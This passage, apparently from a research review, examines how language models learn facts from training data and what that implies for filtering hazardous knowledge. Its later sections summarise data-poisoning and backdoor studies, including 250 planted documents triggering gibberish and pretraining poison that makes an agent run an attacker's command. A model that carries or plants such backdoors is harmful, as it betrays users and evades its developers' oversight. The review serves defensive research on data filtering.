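The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. The model gained about the same amount from a new fact whether it had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. On this evidence, making a model larger improves its sample efficiency for facts, but training it for longer does not. Longer training adds knowledge by exposing the model to more facts, more often.

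Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. The 7-billion-parameter model typically lost about a fifth of its gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. Chang and colleagues extended this trend to estimate when the gain would be gone. For the versions trained on about 500 billion tokens, they estimated 90 billion to 760 billion further tokens for the larger model and 13 billion to 52 billion for the smaller one, depending on how they presented the passages and tested recall.

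A model must therefore see a fact at some minimum frequency to learn it. If it forgets what it gained from each exposure before the next one, it never learns the fact, however long it trains. Chang and colleagues call the time the model takes to forget a fact the learnability threshold. If the threshold were 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need at least 150 evenly spaced exposures to make lasting progress.

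These intervals are rough because the researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. For the larger model, the estimates extend the trend to more than ten times that length. Cutting the batch size (the amount of text the model processes in each training step) to a sixteenth made the interval dozens of times shorter, so the minimum frequency depends on how a developer trains the model as well as on its size.

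### When a rare source goes unlearned

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that models can go abruptly from learning almost none of a set of facts to learning many of them. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with educational web pages and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, completed under 1% of the facts correctly when biographies made up 25% of the text, about as many as by guessing. The score rose to 7% at a share of 30% and to 58% at 45%. Varying the size of the model while keeping the share fixed produced a similar jump.

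Longer training made little difference below the threshold. When biographies made up a fifth of the text, the researchers extended training until the 70-million-parameter model had seen each person described about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. A 410-million-parameter model trained on a larger set of people also failed after about 200 exposures to each. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had filled their capacity after 1,000 exposures, but they weren't learning web text at the same time.

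Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, so an ideal learner would use each unit of capacity where it lowers that average most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size M as

web loss = C + A·M^(−α),

where C, A and α are positive constants. Spending a little more capacity on web text then lowers the loss by αA·M^(−α−1) per unit. Spending it on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency f. The model does better by learning the fact only if f is above a threshold:

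threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(1+α).

Larger models have already learned the more common patterns in web text, so using additional capacity on that text lowers the loss by less. Storing rarer facts then lowers the loss by more than learning further patterns from the web text would.

To test their theory, the researchers varied how often different invented people appeared in the training data, then found the lowest frequency at which models of each size recalled 80% of the facts. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. The theory had predicted an exponent of 1.28, based on how loss on the web text fell with model size.

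The pattern also appeared in about 30 published models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects, and the minimum popularity required again followed a power law with model size. This is weaker evidence, because Gu and colleagues used a subject's Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact about it appeared in training. The slope also varied between families.

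Suppose, for example, that a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens and learns a fact only if more than 1,000 documents state it. (The 1,000 is again made up.) With an exponent of 1.15, this threshold is about 14 times lower for a model ten times as large, and about 200 times lower for one a hundred times as large. If all three train on the same corpus, the number of documents that can leak through the filter without the model learning the fact falls from 1,000 to 70 and then to 5. With the predicted exponent of 1.28, it falls to 52 and then to 3.

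### Dilution by a larger corpus

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more of their training text word for word when the models were larger, the text appeared more often in the training data, or the prompt was longer. All three relationships were log-linear, so each doubling of model size, repetitions or prompt length added a roughly constant amount. Carlini and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models grew. However, developers normally train larger models on more text, which makes each document that gets past the filter a smaller part of the corpus. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found in very small models that deeper models memorized more but that training on more data reduced memorization.

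Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of corpus size in much larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora, each between 0 and 256 times. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on the larger corpus, on nearly every test. It also memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model from the same number of copies.

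Dilution changes the condition that a filter has to meet. The earlier condition was that recall must exceed 1 − k/H, where k is the number of exposures needed and H is the number of hazardous documents. If the model instead needs a frequency of f exposures per token, then k = fT in a corpus of T tokens. If hazardous documents appear at a constant rate of h per token, then H = hT. The corpus length cancels out:

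recall must exceed 1 − f/h.

Therefore, unlike when k was fixed, a larger corpus doesn't by itself require a better filter, but a larger model does, because f falls as the model grows. The table extends the example to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using the measured exponent. In the fourth column, the corpus always contains 10,000 hazardous documents stating the fact. In the last column, the number of these documents grows with the corpus.

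| Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | Leaked documents allowed | Recall needed, 10,000 hazardous documents | Recall needed, hazardous documents grow with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 700 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 500 | 95% | 99.95% |

Larger models have a lower threshold for learning a fact, but their larger training corpora dilute the leaked documents, which almost offsets this. The number of leaked documents allowed therefore only halves as the model grows a hundredfold. The filter's miss rate also only has to halve if the supply of hazardous documents is fixed, but it has to fall 200-fold if the supply grows in proportion to the corpus. The real supply probably grows more slowly than the corpus.

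The same power law can be used to estimate how much a filter delays learning. A filter with 98% recall leaves a fact in the corpus at a fiftieth of its original frequency. The model then has to be about 30 times larger for the threshold to fall fiftyfold, which takes about 900 times the compute in compute-optimal training. With 90% recall the model has to be about 7 times larger, and with 99.9% recall about 400 times. If the supply of hazardous text grows in proportion to the corpus, these factors are the same for common and rare facts and at every model size.

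A filter with fixed recall would then keep the same relative benefit as models grow, but its absolute benefit for any particular fact would end at some model size. The medical experiments had a more favourable result, since the slowdown was still growing at 1.8 billion parameters. However, they measured average loss on medical text, which depends on much more than whether the model has learned particular facts.

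These calculations extend a trend from small models to much larger ones. Gu and colleagues used no model above 6.9 billion parameters in their controlled experiments, and their theory assumes that a model uses its capacity optimally. Real thresholds are probably less sharp. Gu and colleagues note that facts and procedures differ in difficulty, so a varied subject may not show one abrupt transition. The Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens also did slightly better on some test questions after training on them only once. A single exposure can therefore help a model choose between given answers, even if it could not produce the answer unprompted.

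### When the leaks occur

How much a model memorizes from leaked documents also depends on when they appear in training. In further Hubble experiments, the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the extra texts during only part of training. Models given the texts only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end. Models given them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model given the same texts throughout training.

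Filtering also matters early in training. Rathi and Radford's models lost most of the slowdown when they trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run. The most likely reason is that those models saw medical text constantly during that time and could build on it later with related text that the filter let through. The Hubble models saw only isolated passages, each at most 256 times. The effect of a few documents leaking early may therefore fade, while a long period without a filter lastingly weakens the filter's effect.

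Leaks late in training are especially concerning because developers often finish training on a smaller, richer selection of text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A filter for that stage has less text to check, so a developer could use a slower and more accurate classifier.

### Making rare facts easier to learn

The total amount of leaked text matters less than how many facts it covers. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on text that was one-fifth biographies, covering 1.28 million people, and it recalled almost nothing from them. They then dropped some people at random but kept biographies at a fifth of the text, so each remaining person appeared more often. The model recalled about 40% of the original facts when 56% of the people remained, but about 1% when 62.5% remained. This supports the earlier concern about a filter's misses clustering on the same facts.

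*Cram Less to Fit More*, a 2026 study of fact capacity, found a similar effect of competition. When the training data contains more information than a model can hold, the model learns fewer facts than its capacity allows. The shortfall grows when a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, as on the web. The study proposes selecting training data to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. With this method, a model with 110 million parameters learned 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

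Developers want models to learn rare facts, because users ask about obscure subjects. But a method that makes rare facts easier to learn will usually also make the facts in leaked documents easier to learn. Gu and colleagues also tried adding short, compact versions of Wikipedia biographies to the training text, which raised the number of facts learned by up to 20 times. If a developer rewrote a whole corpus this way, the model would see the facts in each leaked document several times. A model could then become more sample-efficient without getting larger, and a filter that used to be good enough might stop being so when the training method changes.

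Filtering is therefore easier before rewriting than after. After rewriting, a developer has to catch every version of a hazardous document instead of just one, and some versions may lack the terms or style that the filter detects.

### Reciting a text, recalling a fact and using a skill

How many times a model must see a fact also depends on what the researcher counts as learning it. Learning could mean reciting a passage, recalling a fact from it in different words, or using what it taught to do something new. Carlini and colleagues' results concern only recitation. That is a poor measure of danger, because a model can repeat a paragraph about a pathogen without being able to answer a question about it, and can know a fact without repeating any text exactly.

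Allen-Zhu and Li tested the difference by training a model to answer questions about half of the invented people and then asking it about the other half. When the biographies had varied wording, the model could answer questions about almost everything it had memorized. When each person had one fixed biography, it could complete the original sentences but could answer almost none of the questions. So the figures of 1 and 2 bits per parameter for varied biographies are for facts the model can recall in a new form.

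The Hubble models showed the same distinction on a larger scale. After seeing a biography 16 times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could identify a missing detail nearly every time if the prompt contained most of the rest. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Training on paraphrases instead of exact copies improved recall from the name alone, at least for texts the model saw many times. Ten different documents that state a dangerous fact are therefore probably worse than ten copies of one document, so a developer who counts leaks should count different documents and exact copies separately.

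Chang and colleagues tested how well their models combined facts from several sentences of a passage. Each exposure to the passage improved this ability less than it improved reciting the passage or recognizing a paraphrase, but the models usually lost the improvement more slowly. In the Hubble experiments, seeing the answers to test questions rarely helped the models answer new questions from the same test. On one test of common-sense reasoning, the models did worse on questions they had seen in another format than on questions they had never seen.

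Simple skills can still have frequency thresholds. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, with new random numbers each time. Models again went abruptly from failing to succeeding as the examples became more frequent or the models got larger. One model solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible ones, so it had learned the procedure rather than just memorizing answers. In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a model with 70 million parameters also reached 60% after seeing fewer than 3,500 distinct examples.

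These procedures are far simpler than planning laboratory work or attacking a computer network, and we can't infer from them how many exposures a dangerous skill would take. Most of the other exposure counts are for single facts. If a task requires ten facts, the one that appears least often in the leaked text determines how large a model must be to do the task from memory. A model that can work out that fact from the other nine could be smaller.

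## 250 poisoned documents and what they say about leaked text

An experiment from October 2025 seems to contradict the finding that a fact's frequency in the training data matters more than the number of times a model sees it. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of models of several sizes. About 250 documents were enough to change the behaviour of every model, however much other text it trained on. Shilov and colleagues rely on this result when they argue that larger models will need more accurate filters.

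### The experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the corpus and trained three models for each combination of model size and document count. The documents taught a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The models produced gibberish after a rare phrase and otherwise wrote normally.

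The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The larger models may even have needed slightly fewer poisoned documents. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 of them, and the two largest models did so after about 100 to 125.

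### Why the result worried people who rely on filters

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as corpora grow. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the study undermined conventional wisdom in the industry. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models get larger, because a larger corpus has more places to plant the same number of documents.

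The same reasoning applies to a filter that misses a fixed percentage of hazardous text. Suppose one document in 100,000 states a particular dangerous fact, the filter catches 98% of those documents, and any model learns the fact from 250 documents.

| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 300 million | 30 billion |
| Documents stating the fact | 3,000 | 300,000 |
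| Leaked documents at 98% recall | 60 | 6,000 |
| Recall needed to leak fewer than 250 | 91.7% | 99.92% |

The filter leaks one document in 5 million from each corpus. That leaves too few in the smaller corpus for a model to learn the fact, but 24 times as many as needed in the larger one. Even if the supply of hazardous text were so limited that the larger corpus held only ten times as many documents stating the fact, 600 would leak, which is still more than enough.

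### Number or frequency

The main result is consistent with the frequency thresholds that Gu and colleagues measured for facts. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, those thresholds imply that the number of documents needed falls by only about 37% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An experiment with 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss a difference that small.

To separate the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their frequency, a researcher has to change the amount of text while keeping the model the same size. Souly and colleagues did this by also training the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of planted documents needed was about the same in both cases, even though their frequency in the larger amount of text was only about a quarter as high. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned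 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the other training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples needed.

For these backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. But the Hubble models memorized less from the same number of copies when the corpus was five times as large. The most likely reason for the difference is that a backdoor's trigger appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so training on other documents does little to change the model's response to it. A fact about a pathogen shares vocabulary with thousands of other facts, and learning those can interfere with the model's memory of it.

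However, when Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued training it on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. This fading could matter in much larger corpora. In the 13-billion-parameter run, the model saw a planted document about once every billion tokens. Chang and colleagues estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 90 billion tokens to forget what it gained from a passage, so the model in that run had little time to forget one document before seeing the next. Spread over 26 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be about 100 billion tokens apart. More documents might then be needed, unless larger models forget slowly enough to make up for the longer gaps.

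The share of bad text can still be the better measure for broader effects. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ followed a power law in the corrupted share ε,

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Average loss on a subject is closer to this kind of measurement than to a backdoor, which is another reason not to apply the number 250 to results such as Rathi and Radford's.

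### One association and many facts

All 250 documents taught the model a single association, to produce gibberish after a trigger, which requires no understanding of a subject. Each document also demonstrated the behaviour at length, whereas a leaked paper may mention the dangerous fact in one sentence.

A technical skill consists of many linked facts. Suppose a task requires 50 of them and the model needs 250 exposures to each. If every leaked document states one fact, the filter has to miss at least 12,500 documents before the model can do the task from memory. In the larger corpus above, 6,000 leaked documents would give only 120 exposures to each fact if spread evenly. But a review article might state all 50 facts, and then 250 such articles would be enough.

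The analogy doesn't always overstate the risk from leaked text, because a model may need fewer than 250 documents to learn a fact. The larger Hubble model learned some biographical details from only 16 exposures. Leaked facts should also be easier to learn than planted nonsense, since they are mostly true and fit with the permitted science the model learns from the rest of the corpus.

The experiment shows that a tiny share of the training text can have a large effect, and that adding clean text does not necessarily weaken that effect. A very low leakage percentage therefore does not show that a filter is good enough. It would be more useful to estimate how many leaked documents state each important fact, although this is much harder to measure than average recall.

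### Preferences and more complex behaviour

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that their result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour in a frontier model, because they tested getting much smaller models to output gibberish.

Two studies from 2026 planted something closer to content. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. They report the planted text as a share of the corpus, and multiplying that share by the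 corpus size gives the absolute amount. The table pairs models that saw similar amounts of planted text, although the larger model in each pair had a corpus about 9 to 11 times as large. The shifts are in percentage points, relative to a model of the same size trained without the planted text.

| Planted tokens, approximately | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million | 9.5 | 709 million | 11.1 |
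| 560,000 | 150 million | 16.0 | 1.3 billion | 11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million | 18.6 | 709 million | 17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million | 20.1 | 1.3 billion | 18.7 |

The absolute amount of planted text predicts the shift fairly well, but its share of the training data does not. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough therefore seems to hold for a simple preference as well as for gibberish, at least in small models. The last two rows are weaker evidence than the first two, since the shift never went much above 20 points however much text the researchers planted.

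Most of the preference disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to get a model working as an agent on a user's computer to run an attacker's command whenever a certain cue appeared. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% coming from planted documents. After post-training on clean data, they gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt. With a cue that occurs naturally in the user's files, the smallest model ran the command at least once on 13.1% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%.

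All three models saw the same planted text in the same amount of other text, so the difference comes from model size. This supports the worry that larger models learn more from each leaked document. But the researchers planted around 500,000 documents. When they planted only 2,500, using a different and less effective cue, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full amount. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, and they had almost no effect, although both percentages come from single training runs.

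The more complex behaviour may have needed more documents, but it also had to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor before post-training, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive it. Leaked knowledge probably survives post-training better than a backdoor or a preference, because training a model to refuse a request usually leaves the relevant knowledge in its weights.

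Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop such attacks. That is reasonable for deliberate attacks, because attackers can write their documents to look harmless. It is less clearly true of leaked text, which nobody wrote to get past a filter.

### Implanted beliefs

Experiments that teach a model false facts are closer to the problem of leaked knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had language models write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually on one claim at a time, using equal numbers of these documents and ordinary web pages.

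The researchers compared training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically began to accept the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens), which is 8 to 40 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor required. Claims that contradicted basic science required still more.

After training on 40,000 documents, the model usually used the claim when writing software or estimating related quantities, and it often defended the claim when another model argued against it. This behavior resembles the knowledge that filtering is meant to prevent more closely than a fixed response to a trigger does.

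Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Training on more varied documents hardly improved models' answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made them much better at applying the claim to related problems. A test of recall alone could therefore miss the main harm from a varied set of leaked documents.

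These numbers don't convert easily into a limit for leaked documents. They may be too high, because the training claims contradicted what the model had already learned. Claims to which the model assigned a higher probability before training were easier to instill, so a leaked fact that agrees with the permitted science should need fewer documents. But the numbers may also be too low, because half of the documents in each run concerned a single claim, whereas in pretraining the same documents would be scattered among billions of others.

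*Layer of Truth* (2025) shows how much this concentration can matter. It continued pretraining existing models on text containing false answers, and their beliefs changed in abrupt steps. When all of the text was false, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. Beliefs about common facts changed more than beliefs about specialized ones, so technical knowledge might take more text to alter. But this study, too, tested replacing existing beliefs rather than teaching models something they didn't know.

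Slocum and colleagues also found some evidence that the method becomes more effective as models grow, which fits the results on backdoors. But the number of different documents may matter less than the number of times the model trains on them. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents for the same total amount of training, the rate of belief in plausible claims stayed about the same. For one implausible claim, the rate fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

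## Repeating scarce data and what that does to leaked documents

Most of the calculations so far assume one pass over the corpus. Developers now often make several passes over their best text, so a document that gets past the filter can reach the model several times.

### Why developers repeat text

A compute-optimal model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much text, but the supply of good text grows more slowly. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its first Llama model on about 1 trillion tokens and its Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion. Filtering for quality shrinks the supply further. DCLM-Baseline, an open dataset of heavily filtered web pages, has 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need more than five passes over it.

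Developers used to train language models with a single pass over the data, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as one pass over four times as much text. One of their larger models made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion. Further passes helped less and less, and those beyond about 16 added very little.

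The useful number of passes also depends on how many tokens a model trains on relative to its size. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) used models of up to 361 million parameters to measure how many passes it took before repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as new ones. It took four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for models trained on 300. Developers who train small models for a long time therefore have more reason to repeat text.

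*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared repetition with looser filtering. DCLM-Baseline is the top tenth of a larger dataset, RefinedWeb, as ranked by a quality classifier. For the same total amount of training, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb on an average of 22 tasks, but only when the researchers also strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. New text of the same quality would still have been better. Models with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 after one pass over fresh filtered text and 0.523 after ten passes over a tenth as much.

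This is encouraging for developers who want to remove dangerous text, because they can discard 90% of a corpus and still get a better model. But the model then trains ten times on any dangerous text the filter missed.

### How repetition multiplies leaks

The number of exposures to a leaked fact is

exposures = leaked documents × passes × versions of each document.

Versions matter because corpora increasingly include synthetic text, some of which language models produce by rephrasing existing documents. Suppose a filter misses 40 documents that all state the same dangerous fact, and the model trains on 15 trillion tokens in total. The table compares the resulting exposures with two invented thresholds for learning the fact.

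| Treatment of the leaked documents | Exposures | Enough if the model needs 100? | Enough if it needs 1,000? | Average gap between exposures, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, one version | 40 | No | No | 375 billion |
| One pass, five versions | 200 | Yes | No | 75 billion |
| Ten passes, one version | 400 | Yes | No | 37.5 billion |
| Ten passes, five versions | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | 7.5 billion |

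With ten passes and five versions, a model that needs 1,000 exposures can learn the fact from 20 leaked documents, and a model that needs 100 can learn it from two. The limit on recall from the one-pass case tightens to match. With e passes over v versions of each of H hazardous documents, a model that needs k exposures stays ignorant only if

recall exceeds 1 − k/(Hev).

For a corpus with 10,000 hazardous documents and a model that needs 1,000 exposures, the required recall rises from 90% to 99.8%.

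This arithmetic treats the total number of exposures as decisive, but for facts, frequency seems to matter more. If a developer repeats and rephrases the whole corpus equally, the leaked documents remain the same share of the training text, so a fact that was too rare to learn may stay too rare. The table's total is always 15 trillion tokens, so it describes a developer who repeats the source containing the leaks more than the rest of the corpus. That is realistic because developers tend to repeat the text they value most, such as encyclopedias and books, which is also likely to contain technical facts.

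Repeating strictly filtered data can make leaks worse, depending on which leaked documents pass the filter. Suppose the quality classifier in Fang and colleagues' comparison kept a tenth of the leaked documents and a tenth of everything else. Ten passes over the filtered set would then show the model leaked documents as often as one pass over the larger set. If the classifier kept all of the leaked documents, the model would see them ten times as often. The filter would probably keep well-written scientific text and remove most badly written pages. Repetition also means that new text doesn't dilute the leaks, at least for dangerous facts that appear in only a limited number of documents.

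Because varied wordings teach a fact better than exact copies do, five versions of a leaked document shown twice each may teach a model more of its content than one version shown ten times. Kazdan and colleagues give another reason to count each version as a full exposure. They compared how training on a document and on an altered copy of it would change a model's weights. The copies had missing words, swapped characters or odd capitalization, or were translations. In weaker models, the weight changes mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, the original and the copy changed the weights in more similar directions. The researchers did not test model-written paraphrases, but those probably work the same way.

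### How memory grows with repetition

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. The training text included excerpts from old books, each repeated between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each level of repetition. The researchers prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 46 of the 500 excerpts it had seen 32 times, 131 of the 500 it had seen 64 times, and 248 of the 500 it had seen 128 times. The smallest model never reproduced 8,000 tokens, and no model reproduced more than 50 tokens of an excerpt it had seen fewer than eight times.

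Reciting thousands of tokens is a much stricter test than recalling one fact, so these counts are probably too high for leaked knowledge. But they agree with *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), which also repeated book excerpts and found that, in ordinary left-to-right training, the amount a model could recite grew with the logarithm of the number of repeats before levelling off.

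Memorization can therefore keep growing after repetition has stopped improving the model's general performance. Because that improvement stops, developers have a reason to stop after perhaps four to sixteen passes, which limits how much repetition increases the model's exposure to leaked documents. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, especially for larger models and smaller datasets.

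Repeating a small part of the corpus many times can harm a model's overall performance. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 90% new text and 10% repeated text. When the repeated text was 0.1% of the data shown 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did less damage. The damage was worst around the point where the model had memorized the repeated text, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing it used up much of the model's capacity.

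Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with the amount of training matched to each model's size. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for one with 344 million, while the amount of text repeated that many times grew from about 50,000 tokens to 4.5 million. At about 155 repeats, the larger model ended with a loss that a model trained without repeats would reach with 67% of the compute.

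If the damage peaks when a model is barely able to memorize the repeated text, then a model ten times as large memorizes about 90 times as much text from a ninth as many repeats. This supports the worry that better models need fewer exposures, but only indirectly, because the researchers measured loss on new text and not what the models memorized. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely, since for very large models it predicts that the damage peaks at less than one repeat.

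### Whether spacing matters

Chai and Xiong compared two ways of repeating the same text the same number of times. The model either made successive passes over the whole corpus or trained on each chunk several times in a row before moving on. Repeating each chunk in a row raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a large difference. It also nearly closed the gap between the model's loss on new text and its loss on text it had trained on, so the model probably kept little specific memory of the training text.

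Training over several epochs spaces out repeats because each document returns once per pass, but the gap can be too long. In ten passes over 1.5 trillion tokens, a single document returns only every 1.5 trillion tokens. On Chang and colleagues' estimates, a 7-billion-parameter model would forget the document before then, so it might never learn a fact that only one leaked document states. If 40 documents state the fact, it recurs every 37.5 billion tokens on average. Repetition is therefore most dangerous for facts that several leaked documents share.

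Timing also matters in fine-tuning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted secrets in fine-tuning data. In a simple email-rewriting task, models memorized the secrets more strongly when they appeared later in training, with the number of appearances held fixed. The spacing between appearances also affected memorization, even when the last appearance fell in the same part of training.

Some developers may start to choose the spacing between repeats deliberately. *When to Review* (2026) presents a method for continued pretraining that brings back the examples a model retains poorly. The method recovered older knowledge that models lost in ordinary continued training. A rare fact from a leaked document would be hard for a model to retain, so a schedule like this might repeat it more often than common knowledge.

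### When the best quality filter is no filter

Fang and colleagues found that strict filtering and repetition beat looser filtering when compute is limited. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what happens when compute is plentiful. They applied five common quality filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 2%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for as many passes as were useful.

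The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can absorb poor text without it interfering with what the model learns from good text. Their models could even benefit from extra web pages with the words in random order. A large model can still learn something from a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, because "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

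The unfiltered version needed more training to win when the pool of text was larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Extending the trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would become the best option at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The estimate is very uncertain because it extends the results by more than four orders of magnitude in pool size. Until compute reaches that level, developers have more reason to filter heavily and repeat what is left.

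These results are about usefulness, which the researchers measured mainly by loss on general text. The five filters screen for things such as repetitive or non-English pages, not for dangerous knowledge. A safety filter is meant to make the model worse at something, so a lower loss without it isn't a reason to avoid using it.

The results could still make safety filtering harder. Quality filters probably remove some dangerous text by accident, including the foreign-language and badly formatted pages that a safety classifier is most likely to misjudge. The English filter alone kept 28% of the sample, so a developer who dropped it would have about three and a half times as much text to check for danger. If large models can learn from shuffled words, they may also learn something from a copy of a hazardous paper too garbled for any classifier to recognize.

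A developer short of text would also have more reason to restore text that a filter wrongly removed. This pressure should be weak for a narrow safety filter, though, because it removes much less text. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed less than a tenth of their documents, while the quality filters that Mohri and colleagues tested removed between half and 98% of the text. The pressure would be stronger for the broad filters that Wei thought Anthropic would need.

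### Keeping leaks from multiplying

Deduplication removes extra copies of documents. According to research summarized in *FictionalQA* (2025), it reduces memorization and often improves the model. It matters more in larger corpora because they contain more copies. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. A leaked document may therefore appear several times in a very large corpus.

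Removing exact copies is not enough to prevent memorization. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that near-duplicates account for most of what models memorize from large corpora. Deduplication also keeps different documents that state the same fact, and it doesn't stop a model from training repeatedly on the copy that remains.

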